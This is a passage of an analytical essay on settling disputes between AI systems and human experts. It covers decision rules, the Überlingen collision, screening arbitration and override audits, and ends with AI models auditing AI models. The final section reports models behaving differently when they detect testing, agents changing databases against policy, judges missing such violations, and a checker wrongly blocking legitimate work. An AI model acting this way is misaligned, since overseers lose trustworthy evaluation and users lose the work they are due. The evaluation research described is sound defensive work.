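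Letting the machine decide beats letting the expert decide on every measure, but only because the example assumes the machine is better at both finding problems and clearing harmless cases. Sending disagreements to a third reviewer works better still, but it requires 1,412 extra reviews, because the machine and the expert disagree on 26 real problems and 1,386 harmless cases. The third reviewer catches about 21 of the 26 problems and wrongly flags about 139 of the 1,386 harmless cases. This rule amounts to a majority vote among three reviewers, so one reviewer's mistake can't decide a case by itself.

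Letting either side stop the action catches about five more problems than the third reviewer does, but it causes about 1,250 more false alarms, or 240 for each extra problem. It also takes about 2,000 fewer human readings. If clearing up a false alarm takes less work than about 1.6 readings, then letting either side stop the action is safer and takes less work overall. A software team that can settle most alarms by running a quick test may meet this condition, but a hospital that has to follow up each alarm with a biopsy does not.

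Requiring the machine and the expert to agree misses 28 of the 100 problems, but it suits an organization with far more alarms than people to check them. Many experts would resent this rule because a problem that only the expert notices does not count. If the expert reads only what the machine flags, they never get the chance to notice such a problem.

The figures also help show where Jongsma and Sand's objection applies. When the machine and the expert both clear a case, they are almost never wrong, so demanding a justification each time would be wasteful. But when both flag a case, they are wrong 41 percent of the time. When a problem is rare, a case that both flag still deserves a check before anyone takes drastic action.

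The calculation also assumes that people can safely pause while they find out more. A code change can usually wait a day, but for Parker's patient, pausing means withholding the drug, which is what Parker recommends and the AI opposes. Giving either side the power to stop treatment would therefore let Parker decide.

### When the third reviewer repeats a mistake

The advantage of a third reviewer depends heavily on their independence from the expert. If the third reviewer repeats the expert's verdict in half of the split cases and judges independently in the other half, the number of problems caught falls from 93 to 86, and false alarms rise from 188 to 589. The organization would then catch more problems and raise fewer false alarms by relying on the machine alone. If the third reviewer always repeats the expert's verdict, the results are the same as if the expert had decided alone, but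 the organization has paid for 1,412 more reviews.

A third reviewer could easily make the same mistake as the first radiologist. The reviewer may have trained in the same department, see the same misleading shadow on the scan, or be a junior colleague who knows what the department head thinks. Hanhart and Zohar describe a radiologist's misses as largely uncorrelated from one patient to the next, but the third-reviewer rule requires two radiologists' errors on the same patient to be unrelated.

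A reviewer who always follows the machine is no better, since the results are the same as letting the machine decide. A third reviewer also can't catch a problem in a case that the first two both cleared. If the expert misses the same ten problems as the machine and ten others, even a fully independent third reviewer raises the total caught to only 88. Letting either side stop a case would catch 90 instead of 98.

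### The collision at Überlingen

Aviation settled one kind of disagreement in the machine's favor after an accident in which two crews followed different rules. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and warns of a collision. At these altitudes, it gives a first alert when the planes are about 48 seconds from their closest point, and pilots should look for the other plane but not yet maneuver. At about 35 seconds, it tells them to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

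One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic that night from two workstations about ten feet apart, while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not get through. The account in the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the US aviation regulator, gives the sequence almost second by second:

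| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

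The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on the flight, pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb. "He is guiding us down," the commander answered, meaning the controller. The copilot repeated the point five seconds before the planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

The controller did not know what either crew's system had advised. The controller was busy with another flight at the other workstation when the Boeing's crew reported its descent. The controller had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was to their right, although their display had shown it approaching from the left.

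Investigators concluded that each crew had followed its training. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control in one place and told pilots to follow it in another. The Boeing operator's manual clearly told crews to obey the system. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, listed these contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich among the systemic causes in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

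There had been a warning 17 months earlier, when a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS then issued an instruction to climb, but the crew kept descending, while the other plane also descended, following its own TCAS. The crews saw each other and avoided a collision, though the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

In March 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, adopted stronger procedures, which took effect that November. It stressed that pilots should follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Engineers also changed TCAS, and a version published in 2008 can reverse its instructions in more situations, including some in which one crew has gone the wrong way.

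### When a machine should have priority

Pilots who follow this rule treat TCAS as an authority in Keren's sense, because they act on its instruction instead of weighing it against the controller's. Several conditions justify this, but few of them hold in a hospital.

TCAS's designers expect pilots to respond within about five seconds, and a crew that stops to compare opinions may use up the time it needs to escape. The task is also narrow, since TCAS only has to determine whether to go up or down, using measurements such as distance, closing speed and altitude.

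Coordination matters even more. A doctor who ignores an AI system's advice usually doesn't make another patient's treatment any less sound, but the Tupolev's crew, by ignoring TCAS, made the Boeing crew's correct response fatal. Each crew's instruction is safe only if the other crew obeys too, so even an excellent pilot cannot be free to choose case by case. The collision would not have happened if both operators had told their crews to obey TCAS.

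Two other facts strengthen the case for following TCAS over the controller. TCAS issues a command only when ordinary traffic control has failed to keep the planes apart, so the controller's good record on normal days is poor evidence of how reliable the controller will be then. Obeying a needless command also causes little disruption. According to guidance from before the accident, the typical change in altitude was 300 to 500 feet.

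A sepsis alert meets almost none of these conditions. The doctor may have to act quickly, but usually has time to examine the patient. The treatment depends on facts the software may not have, such as whether the patient has a dialysis catheter, and no other patient's safety depends on the doctor following the alert. Giving a patient two litres of fluid unnecessarily can do more harm than changing altitude unnecessarily. Code review is slower still, and an engineer and an AI reviewer who disagree about a design can spend a week discussing it without endangering anyone.

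Letting the system decide can also be justified when there is no urgency. Since 2018, American regulators have allowed a system called IDx-DR to read photographs of the retina without a doctor's review. Eye screening isn't urgent, but the question is narrow, researchers have measured the accuracy of such systems on large numbers of patients, and a positive result leads to a referral, not straight to treatment. Hanhart and Zohar object that the clinician then has an image and a verdict with no way to check one against the other. That is a strong reason to test the system regularly on the kinds of patients a clinic sees, but a weaker reason to require a human reading each time, especially where patients would otherwise get no screening.

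### Matching the rule to the case

The choice of rule depends mainly on how much time there is, whether people can undo the action, how bad a missed problem would be, whether anyone has measured the reviewers' accuracy on similar cases, and what information the machine lacks.

| Features of the case | Rule |
|---|---|
| Seconds to act, a narrow and well-tested task, and little harm from obeying a false alarm | Machine decides |
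| Work can pause safely, and a miss would be grave or permanent | Either can stop |
| The alarm would trigger a harmful or irreversible step, or there are too few people to check every alarm | Both must agree |
| The dispute is about a fact, there is time, and neither side has a clearly better record | Independent third reviewer |
| The expert can name a relevant fact that the machine lacked, and someone can confirm it | Expert may overrule |
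| The two sides accept the facts but would take different risks | The patient, or whoever else bears the risk, decides |

A case may fit more than one row, often because it involves more than one action. An organization can then apply a different rule to each action. For suspected sepsis, a hospital could let either the alert or the nurse trigger a blood test, since the test does little harm and a missed case could be fatal. It could require a clinician to agree before anyone gives a large volume of fluid, which is hard to remove from a patient whose kidneys have failed.

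Any rule that lets someone stop an action also needs a time limit and a named person who can end the stop. A patient with dangerously low blood pressure can't wait for a committee. In Henderson, such a rule would have let Hart halt the fluids for a few minutes and required a physician to come and decide.

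## Adjudicating a disputed finding and auditing overrides

In British breast screening, two specialists read every mammogram. If they disagree about whether to call the woman back for tests, a third reader usually decides, which is called arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested arbitration with AI in place of the second specialist. They took past scans of 50,000 women from two screening centres and paired the first reader's original decision with an AI system's. According to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, 22 readers then arbitrated under the centres' real local rules. They read 8,732 cases.

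After arbitration, one person and the AI were about as accurate as two people. The researchers could rule out a loss of 5 percent or more in sensitivity or specificity, although a smaller loss would still mean a few more missed cancers in every hundred. The arbiters helped by rejecting false alarms from the AI. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that arbitrations rose by 142 percent at one centre and 22 percent at the other. Total work still fell, because the AI took over 50,000 second readings. But the increases in arbitration differed so much that a third centre could not use them to predict its own arbitration workload.

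Breast screening services had this routine before AI arrived. An organization that has to build one can use six steps:

1. Both sides record their verdicts and reasons before either can revise them.
2. They write down what evidence would settle the dispute.
3. Someone hides which verdict came from the machine.
4. A reviewer with no stake in the answer examines the case.
5. The reviewer decides by a deadline.
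6. Someone finds out what happened afterwards.

### Recording both judgments

People and AI systems both tend to drift toward an answer they have already seen, as they did in the diagnosis trial described earlier. If an organization records only final positions, some disputes will go unrecorded, and nobody can tell later who gave way or why.

The reasons for a verdict are as important as the verdict itself. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel, an AI agent that reviews the blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that chronically ill patients take at home. The agent rated 500 readings on a four-level scale from "not an issue" to "emergency", and three clinicians from a panel of six also rated each one. The majority of the clinicians rated an 87-year-old woman's weight of 72.05 kg "not an issue". The agent rated it urgent, noting that she had left hospital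 a day earlier and had gained 11.6 to 13.1 pounds in about two days, a sign of fluid retention.

A reviewer can quickly check a discharge date and a list of past weights. If the agent had recorded only the word "urgent", the reviewer would have had to search the patient's whole file for the reason.

### Saying what would settle the matter

Next, each side should write down what evidence would change its conclusion, such as a biopsy result, a test that makes the program crash, or a page number. Otherwise the adjudicator may answer a question that nobody was arguing about.

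The kind of evidence needed also determines who can act as reviewer, as a study of scientific peer review illustrates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models. For each one, a scientist who knew the subfield judged whether it was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

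| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models were therefore wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of what they wrote was worth reading. The last column probably makes them look better than they are, because their instructions limited them to five major issues per paper, while human reviewers also listed small corrections. These models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

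The scientists made 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews. In 37, they complained that the AI had wrongly reported something missing from the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied that lines 489 to 496 described the correction, so anyone who can read the paper could settle the dispute by checking those lines.

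A larger group, of 54 comments, concerned criticisms that ignored a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for example, criticized a particle physics paper for not giving outsiders enough detail to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were absent, but explained that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. A reviewer from another field would probably have sided with the AI. Someone who thinks CERN should publish more might also agree with it, but individual authors can't settle that dispute about the norm.

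Rulings on severity are also less repeatable than rulings on fact. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60 percent of the time on how significant it was, with three levels to choose from. If an organization asks one reviewer to settle a dispute about severity, another reviewer might well have decided it differently.

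### Hiding which verdict is the machine's

An adjudicator who knows which verdict came from a machine may trust it too much or too little. In an experiment described earlier, radiologists rated the same advice as worse when they thought it came from AI.

In Zeltzer's study of virtual urgent care visits, the experts who compared the AI's advice with the doctor's knew which was which. The AI came from K Health, which took part in the adjudication, according to Sensible Medicine. Eight of the study's authors were K Health employees. The AI and the doctor differed in 199 visits, and in 111 of these the experts rated at least one party's advice as inadequate or potentially harmful. The worse advice came from the doctor in 71 cases and from the AI in 40. Nobody can tell how much of this large gap reflects the quality of the advice and how much reflects the experts' knowledge of its source.

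Sentinel's adjudicators could also see the agent's full reasoning and the clinicians' original grades from the start. The agent had rated 105 readings as more serious than the clinicians' majority did, 17 of them by at least two levels. Two physicians regraded those 17 separately, then discussed them and agreed on a final grade.

| | At or above the agent's level | In between | Same as the clinicians |
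|---|---|---|---|
| First physician | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Second physician | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| After discussion | 11 | 6 | 0 |

Kim, Kung and colleagues conclude that the physician adjudicators validated all 17 escalations. In six, however, the adjudicators chose a level between the agent's and the clinicians', so the agent had overstated the problem and the clinicians had understated it. The agent was fully right in 11 of the 17, or 65 percent. That is still impressive, because these were its most extreme disagreements with the clinicians. But the original clinicians typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on a reading, depending on the person, so some of the difference may come from the adjudicators taking a closer look with the agent's argument in front of them.

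The company also chose which disagreements to adjudicate. Nobody regraded the 38 readings that the agent rated as less serious than the clinicians did, including 12 that the clinicians considered urgent or an emergency and the agent did not. If the agent was wrong about those 12, patients could have gone without care they needed. An adjudication that covers only one direction of disagreement can't show which side is more reliable overall.

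Deleting the label "AI" may not be enough to hide the source. In the peer-review study, the rating sheet identified the AI reviewers, but the format of their reviews would have revealed them anyway. Each AI criticism had a claim followed by quotations and comments, while human reviewers wrote ordinary paragraphs. Someone outside the dispute can rewrite both sides' reasons in the same short form. The reviewer can also work in two stages, grading the case from the raw evidence first and then reading the two unlabelled arguments. The reviewer can still learn about an overlooked fact, such as the woman's weight gain, in the second stage. If the reviewer then changes the grade, the record shows what changed it.

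Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which compared two AI systems that grade answers, GPT-6 and a much cheaper one called JEV, against an answer key. In a subset of 990 items, at least one system contradicted the key on 163. A member of the research team examined those 163 items and 20 control items without seeing the key or either system's verdict. On questions about whether a given text supported an answer, both systems had made what the key counted as the same mistake on 26 items. The adjudicator found that the text didn't support the key in 24 of them. An adjudicator who had seen the key might easily have approved its answers.

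### Choosing a reviewer with no stake

Employees of the company that sells the system have a stake in the outcome, and so does anyone who has already approved the work or depends on either side for promotion. A reviewer from another team or hospital is often a better adjudicator, if they know the field well enough to recognize its norms.

The adjudicator also has to be consistent. Each clinician in the Sentinel study graded 20 readings again without being told the earlier grade, and the share of grades that matched ranged from 55 to 95 percent. A dispute that goes to the least consistent of them could end differently on another day. An organization can test its adjudicators the same way, by slipping a few cases they have already decided into their work.

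When two adjudicators discuss a case, the record should keep their separate verdicts as well as the joint one. In the K Health study, the first two adjudicators' ratings of the advice were so far apart (for example, optimal and inadequate) in 114 of the 199 disputed visits that a third had to join them. Sensible Medicine points out that the researchers did not report how often the three then reached agreement, or whether the discussion favored the doctor or the AI.

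### Using an AI as the tie-breaker

An AI adjudicator costs little, is always available and has no career to protect. It can also agree with experts about as often as they agree with one another. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether criticisms were correct, it agreed with the first scientist 88 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a second scientist.

An AI used as a tie-breaker may not be independent of the AI whose finding is in dispute. Three AI models from different companies agreed with one another about the significance of a criticism 85 to 89 percent of the time, but with the scientists only 54 to 65 percent of the time. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the scientists'. Nobody has established that the scientists' standard is better, but a tie-breaker that shares the first AI's standard will usually repeat its verdict.

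The researchers also looked at GPT-5.4's mistakes in this role. It rejected 41 criticisms that both scientists had accepted, often because it found something in the paper that answered part of the objection and treated the whole objection as answered. Human reviewers had written 29 of these (71 percent). It also accepted 13 criticisms that both scientists had rejected, and AI models had written 10 of those, typically in precise technical language. The researchers see a bias toward AI-written criticism. The wrongly rejected criticisms are weak evidence for that, since people wrote 63 percent of all the criticisms. The wrongly accepted ones are stronger evidence, but there are only 13, and AI models may have written most of the incorrect criticisms.

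In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tried an AI tie-breaker. Three inexpensive AI judges graded 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. Their combined verdict differed from the human grader's on 121 proofs. Grayzel gave 40 of these to GPT-5.5, a stronger model, without showing it the earlier grades.

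| Dispute | Sampled | Sided with the AI judges | Sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges passed, human failed | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| AI judges failed, human passed | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 22 |

With only 40 cases, an 18 to 22 split is indistinguishable from a coin toss, though it does show that GPT-5.5 did not automatically back the other AIs. The sample also included more than half of the first kind of dispute but only a fifth of the second. If GPT-5.5 ruled in the same proportions within each kind across all 121 disputes, it would side with the AI judges in about 59, or 48 percent.

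GPT-5.5's verdicts didn't show who was right. It usually followed a proof's argument and accepted the broad outline, then based its grade on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. That depends on the competition's rules, and being a better mathematician doesn't give anyone special authority over them.

The grading scale caused other disputes. Human graders could award any score from 0 to 7, with 6 needed to pass, but the AI judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. In 32 of the 45 cases where the AI judges passed a proof that the human failed, the human had given it a 4 or 5. GPT-5.5 was limited to the same four scores, so it couldn't give such a proof a middle score either. Any adjudicator, human or AI, needs to be able to return a verdict that falls between the two sides' positions.

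An AI can still help with the parts of a dispute that someone can check, such as by finding the passage that contains a supposedly missing correction. Each dispute should go to it in a new session, so that its earlier judgments don't affect later ones. In the peer-review study, GPT-5.4 judged many criticisms of a paper in one conversation. Once it had decided that a reviewer was describing the wrong paper, it kept dismissing that reviewer's comments even when they were about the right one.

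### Deadlines and outcomes

A dispute needs a deadline, because without one, whoever benefits from delay wins by default. The deadline should depend on how much harm waiting could do. At Sentinel's emergency level, someone must contact the patient within 60 minutes, so a dispute over whether a reading is an emergency has to end well before then. An "urgent" reading allows 24 hours and a "monitor" reading 14 days. The procedure also needs a default for when the reviewer runs out of time. For a possible emergency, the sensible default is to phone the patient, because a needless call does little harm.

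The adjudicator's decision is an opinion until the outcome is known. In mammography, a cancer missed because an arbiter wrongly overruled the AI may appear only years later. Warren's team could judge the arbiters because they had long-term follow-up for all the women.

HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes a related study of 125,000 women with 39 months of follow-up. With AI as the second reader, the detection rate rose from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. The AI also detected 25 percent of interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a woman has been told her scan was clear. An arbiter who looks at such a scan may see nothing wrong, just as the original readers did, and overrule a correct finding. The override would look correct until follow-up revealed the cancer. Such overrides might be one reason the human-AI pair did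 no better than two human readers once arbiters had the final word.

### Disputes with no fact to find

More evidence would not settle some disputes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists with similar training to use the same guide to rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages from people in distress. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on which quality they were rating, on a measure where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40.

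The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, where an organization would most like a clear answer. Their scores also differed in consistent directions, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach: one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither better measurement nor more raters would remove such differences. Averaging the scores would only hide them, because if one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 and another gives it 5, the average of 3 describes a view that neither holds.

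I think they are right about averaging, but the study doesn't fully establish that the differences are irreconcilable. The psychiatrists saw a single message and reply, with no history, and a clinician would normally want to know whether the person had a plan or had attempted suicide before. The psychiatrists may have made different assumptions about these facts. Some of their disagreement might disappear if they had been told, and three psychiatrists are too few to show how much would remain.

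The second step of the procedure helps distinguish the two kinds of dispute. If the psychiatrists can name a fact that would change their ratings, someone should look for it. If no fact would, a third psychiatrist can only add another clinical philosophy, and the organization has to choose a policy, such as whether its chatbot should immediately direct a suicidal user to a crisis line or first keep the conversation going. Whoever is responsible for the service should make that choice openly, after hearing from clinicians and the people who use it, and apply it to later cases. They should also keep the dissenting view on record in case outcomes support it. Until then, an auditor should not count either side's view as an error.

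### Auditing the overrides

Most overrides never reach an adjudicator because nobody contests them. An audit estimates how many were wrong by reviewing a sample. Suppose experts overruled 1,000 findings last year. An auditor picks 100 of them at random and sends them for blind review, and 6 prove correct. The best estimate is that the experts wrongly dismissed 6 percent of the 1,000 findings, or about 60 real problems.

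A sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error. The 95 percent interval, a range calculated to contain the true figure in at least 95 of 100 such audits, runs from about 22 to 126 problems. If the auditor had sampled 400 findings and 24 were correct, the estimate would still be 60, but the interval would narrow to about 40 to 90. Even if none of the 100 sampled findings had been correct, as many as 36 real problems could remain in the 1,000.

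The estimate can still guide a decision. If 6 percent of overruled findings are real problems, checking every overruled finding again is worthwhile when missing a real problem costs more than about 17 times as much as a check, assuming the check would catch it. The threshold is about 45 times at the low end of the interval and 8 times at the high end. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a check, the organization should start checking without waiting for a larger sample.

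The blind reviewer can also be wrong, and even a low error rate can distort the audit when few findings are real. Suppose only 1 of the 100 findings is real, but the reviewer mistakenly confirms 5 percent of the false ones. The reviewer would then confirm about six findings, and the problem would look six times as large as it is. Somebody should therefore check each confirmed finding again, preferably against a test or a later outcome, which takes little work when there are only six.

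The 1,000 must include every finding that people set aside, whatever they called it, so a software team would also count findings that engineers closed as "won't fix".

An audit of overrides alone can't show how well either side performs. The table below extends the example to all 10,000 cases in the year, with invented figures for the other groups.

| What happened | Cases | Sampled | Real problems in sample | Estimated real problems |
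|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine flagged, expert overruled | 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 60 |
| Machine flagged, expert accepted | 500 | 100 | 80 | 400 |
| Expert flagged, machine cleared | 100 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Neither flagged | 8,400 | 200 | 1 | 42 |

In this example, the experts accepted and acted on about 100 false alarms, more than the number of correct findings they rejected. An audit limited to overrides would miss these false alarms, and managers might conclude that the experts' only fault was too much doubt.

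The cases that neither side flagged contain an estimated 42 real problems, almost as many as the experts overruled. If the auditor ignored this group, the machine would seem to catch 460 of 480 real problems, or 96 percent. Including the group lowers that to 460 of 522, or 88 percent, and lowers the expert's figure from 88 to 80 percent. But the estimate of 42 comes from a single case in a sample of 200, and the interval runs from 1 to about 230. The auditor would need a much larger sample, or could search for problems that surfaced later, as screening services do with interval cancers. In real screening this group is far from empty, since the AI in the study of 125,000 women missed three quarters of the interval cancers, which the human readers had also missed.

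Li and colleagues left a similar gap. Their adjudicator examined every item on which either AI system contradicted the answer key. Where both systems agreed with the key, the adjudicator examined only the controls, so a mistake shared by both systems and the key would probably have gone unnoticed.

Mixing all four groups together also helps keep the review blind, because the reviewer can't assume that an expert has already rejected every finding. The work is manageable. The scientists in the peer-review study averaged about seven minutes per rating, and at that pace the 450 cases in the table would take about 53 hours.

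### Scoring people without punishing good overrides

If managers count only wrong overrides, experts can protect themselves by accepting every finding. In the example, that would have prevented about 60 misses and caused about 940 false alarms. A fair score therefore includes findings an expert wrongly accepted as well as those they wrongly rejected, weighted by the harm each mistake does.

An override can be reasonable and still be wrong. If only 6 percent of similar findings are real and a further check would be costly or harmful, an expert who rejects one has made a sensible decision even if that finding turns out to be real. The auditor should judge the recorded reason using only what the expert could have known at the time, before learning the outcome. Otherwise hindsight will make the expert look careless. The audit should also examine overrides that were correct but poorly justified,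 such as when an expert dismissed a false alert without reading it.

Luck strongly affects error rates in small samples. If 2 of an engineer's 20 audited overrides prove wrong, the error rate is 10 percent, well above the team's 6 percent. But an engineer whose true error rate is 6 percent would do at least that badly about one time in three. In a team of 30 such engineers, about ten would look worse than average by chance alone. A specialist who gets the hardest findings will also make more mistakes than a colleague who gets routine ones, so a comparison has to match cases of similar difficulty.

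For most individuals, an audit is more useful for training than for discipline. The team can discuss each wrong override, look for the fact or habit behind it, and check whether several people made the same mistake. If they did, the cause may be an unclear alert or missing information, which replacing one engineer would not fix. If one person keeps making the same kind of wrong override over several audits, after allowing for the difficulty of the cases, that is a reason to require a second signature on that person's overrides of that kind.

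## Acting on safety findings that AI systems produce about AI systems

AI developers now face a version of this dispute. Before releasing a new model, a company tests it for bad behaviour and dangerous abilities, and other AI systems do much of the testing. An AI judge might read a transcript of the model at work and report that the model lied to a user. Or the model might do so well on an automated test that the company can no longer rule out a dangerous skill. Staff then have to decide whether to believe the finding and whether it should delay the release.

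### How one auditing tool works

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models' conduct, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit starts with a seed, a plain-language instruction describing what to investigate. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, lists more than 170 ready-made seeds in its documentation, *Inspect Petri*.

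An "auditor" model turns the seed into a scenario. It plays the user, makes up tools and their results, and talks with the model under test over many turns. It can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript against a rubric. According to Anthropic, Petri then picks out the most concerning transcripts for people to read. If the judge wrongly scores a transcript as harmless, people may never read it.

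A model may also behave better, or differently, if it detects that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested ways to make Petri's scenarios more convincing, such as running the model inside real coding software. The judge's 22 scores for misbehaviour did not all change in the same direction. With more realistic scenarios, overall scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. A developer therefore can't assume that an artificial test always makes a model look safer than it is. When a model compared the improved scenarios with genuine conversations, it rated the scenarios as less realistic more than half the time.

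The same researchers compared the judge's ratings with human ratings on one question, whether the tested model had said it was being evaluated. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human ratings, so the researchers averaged their scores. That check does not show how well a judge recognizes deception or sabotage.

*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow norms of research integrity, compared two AI judges' verdicts on misconduct with those of three people on 1,000 responses. GPT-5.5 matched the human majority in 90.8 percent of valid cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.5 percent. Across the whole test, however, the two judges agreed with each other 96.3 percent of the time. If each had disagreed with the human majority independently, they would have agreed with each other in at most about 84 percent of cases. They seem to disagree with the human majority in many of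 the same cases, either because they make the same mistakes or because the people were wrong.

How often AI judges agree with people also depends on what they are judging. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three AI judges with human annotators on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators about specific violations, such as damage to the computing environment. They did worse at judging whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track everything the agent did through a long log.

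### Four evaluators, 2,160 episodes

A high agreement rate can also hide what a judge misses, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured those misses directly. AI agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, and could change the company's database, for example by cancelling a booking. Im scored all 2,160 episodes in four ways:

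- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the required actions with a correct answer prepared in advance.
- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript.
- The same judge read the transcript along with the company's policy.
- A simple rule checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had happened.

Two people then labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. Im also gave those 120 to a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table converts Im's error rates into sensitivity and specificity for detecting mishandled requests.

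| Evaluator | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 84% | 80% |
| Simple rule | 50% | 97% |
| AI judge | 8% | 97% |
| AI judge with the policy | 13% | 100% |
| Stronger AI judge | 70% | 77% |

The agents mishandled about 43 percent of requests, according to the human labels. The rate was about 42 percent among episodes that the main AI judge passed, so its approval carried almost no information. Among episodes that the stronger judge passed, the rate was about 23 percent. The main judge gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it read an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 percent of episodes.

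In the 11 most serious errors, an agent changed the database when the policy required it to refuse. The benchmark's scoring and the simple rule caught all 11. The main judge caught none, with or without the policy, and only one when it could read the full transcripts. The stronger judge caught five without the policy and all 11 with it, but with the policy it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect.

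The simple rule had a large blind spot too, missing 25 episodes in which the agent was supposed to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The rule also works only if someone specifies beforehand which requests call for a change.

These labels are an imperfect ground truth. Im and a colleague were the two annotators, and they had to settle 80 of the 360 labels in a meeting. They found it hardest to agree on whether an agent had followed the policy. On that question, none of the four evaluators did better than simply labeling every episode compliant.

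Im also tested an AI checker that reviewed each change before it took effect. In one episode it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was in the record at character 950, but the checker received only the first 800 characters. An engineer could have properly overruled it as a broken-leg exception.

### The threshold that tests could not rule out

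Capability findings are harder to settle, because the dispute is often about what a test result means. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold it calls AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes its automated tests as "rule-out" tests. A low score would have shown that the model was not close to the threshold, but a high score meant only that the tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed it.

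Opus 4.6 scored high on most of the tasks. In one, it made a program run 427 times faster, well past the 300-fold limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) adds that the model scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, just above the limit of 0.6. On a set of hard software problems, the model stayed just below the limit, solving about 21 of 45.

The decision then rested mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better tools, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the five who said it was likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection, and gave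 the final result as none out of 16.

Anthropic had reasons to trust its staff over the tests. The staff had used the model on real work and found that it could not manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself, had trouble revising its plans, and lost track of context in large codebases. No fixed set of short tasks measures these weaknesses well. An internal team that had not run the tests criticized the evidence, and then the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, and the chief executive made the final decision.

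Anthropic also called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and published a report on the risk of sabotage, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. I think this was the best part of the decision, because it made a mistake about the threshold less harmful.

### What METR disputed

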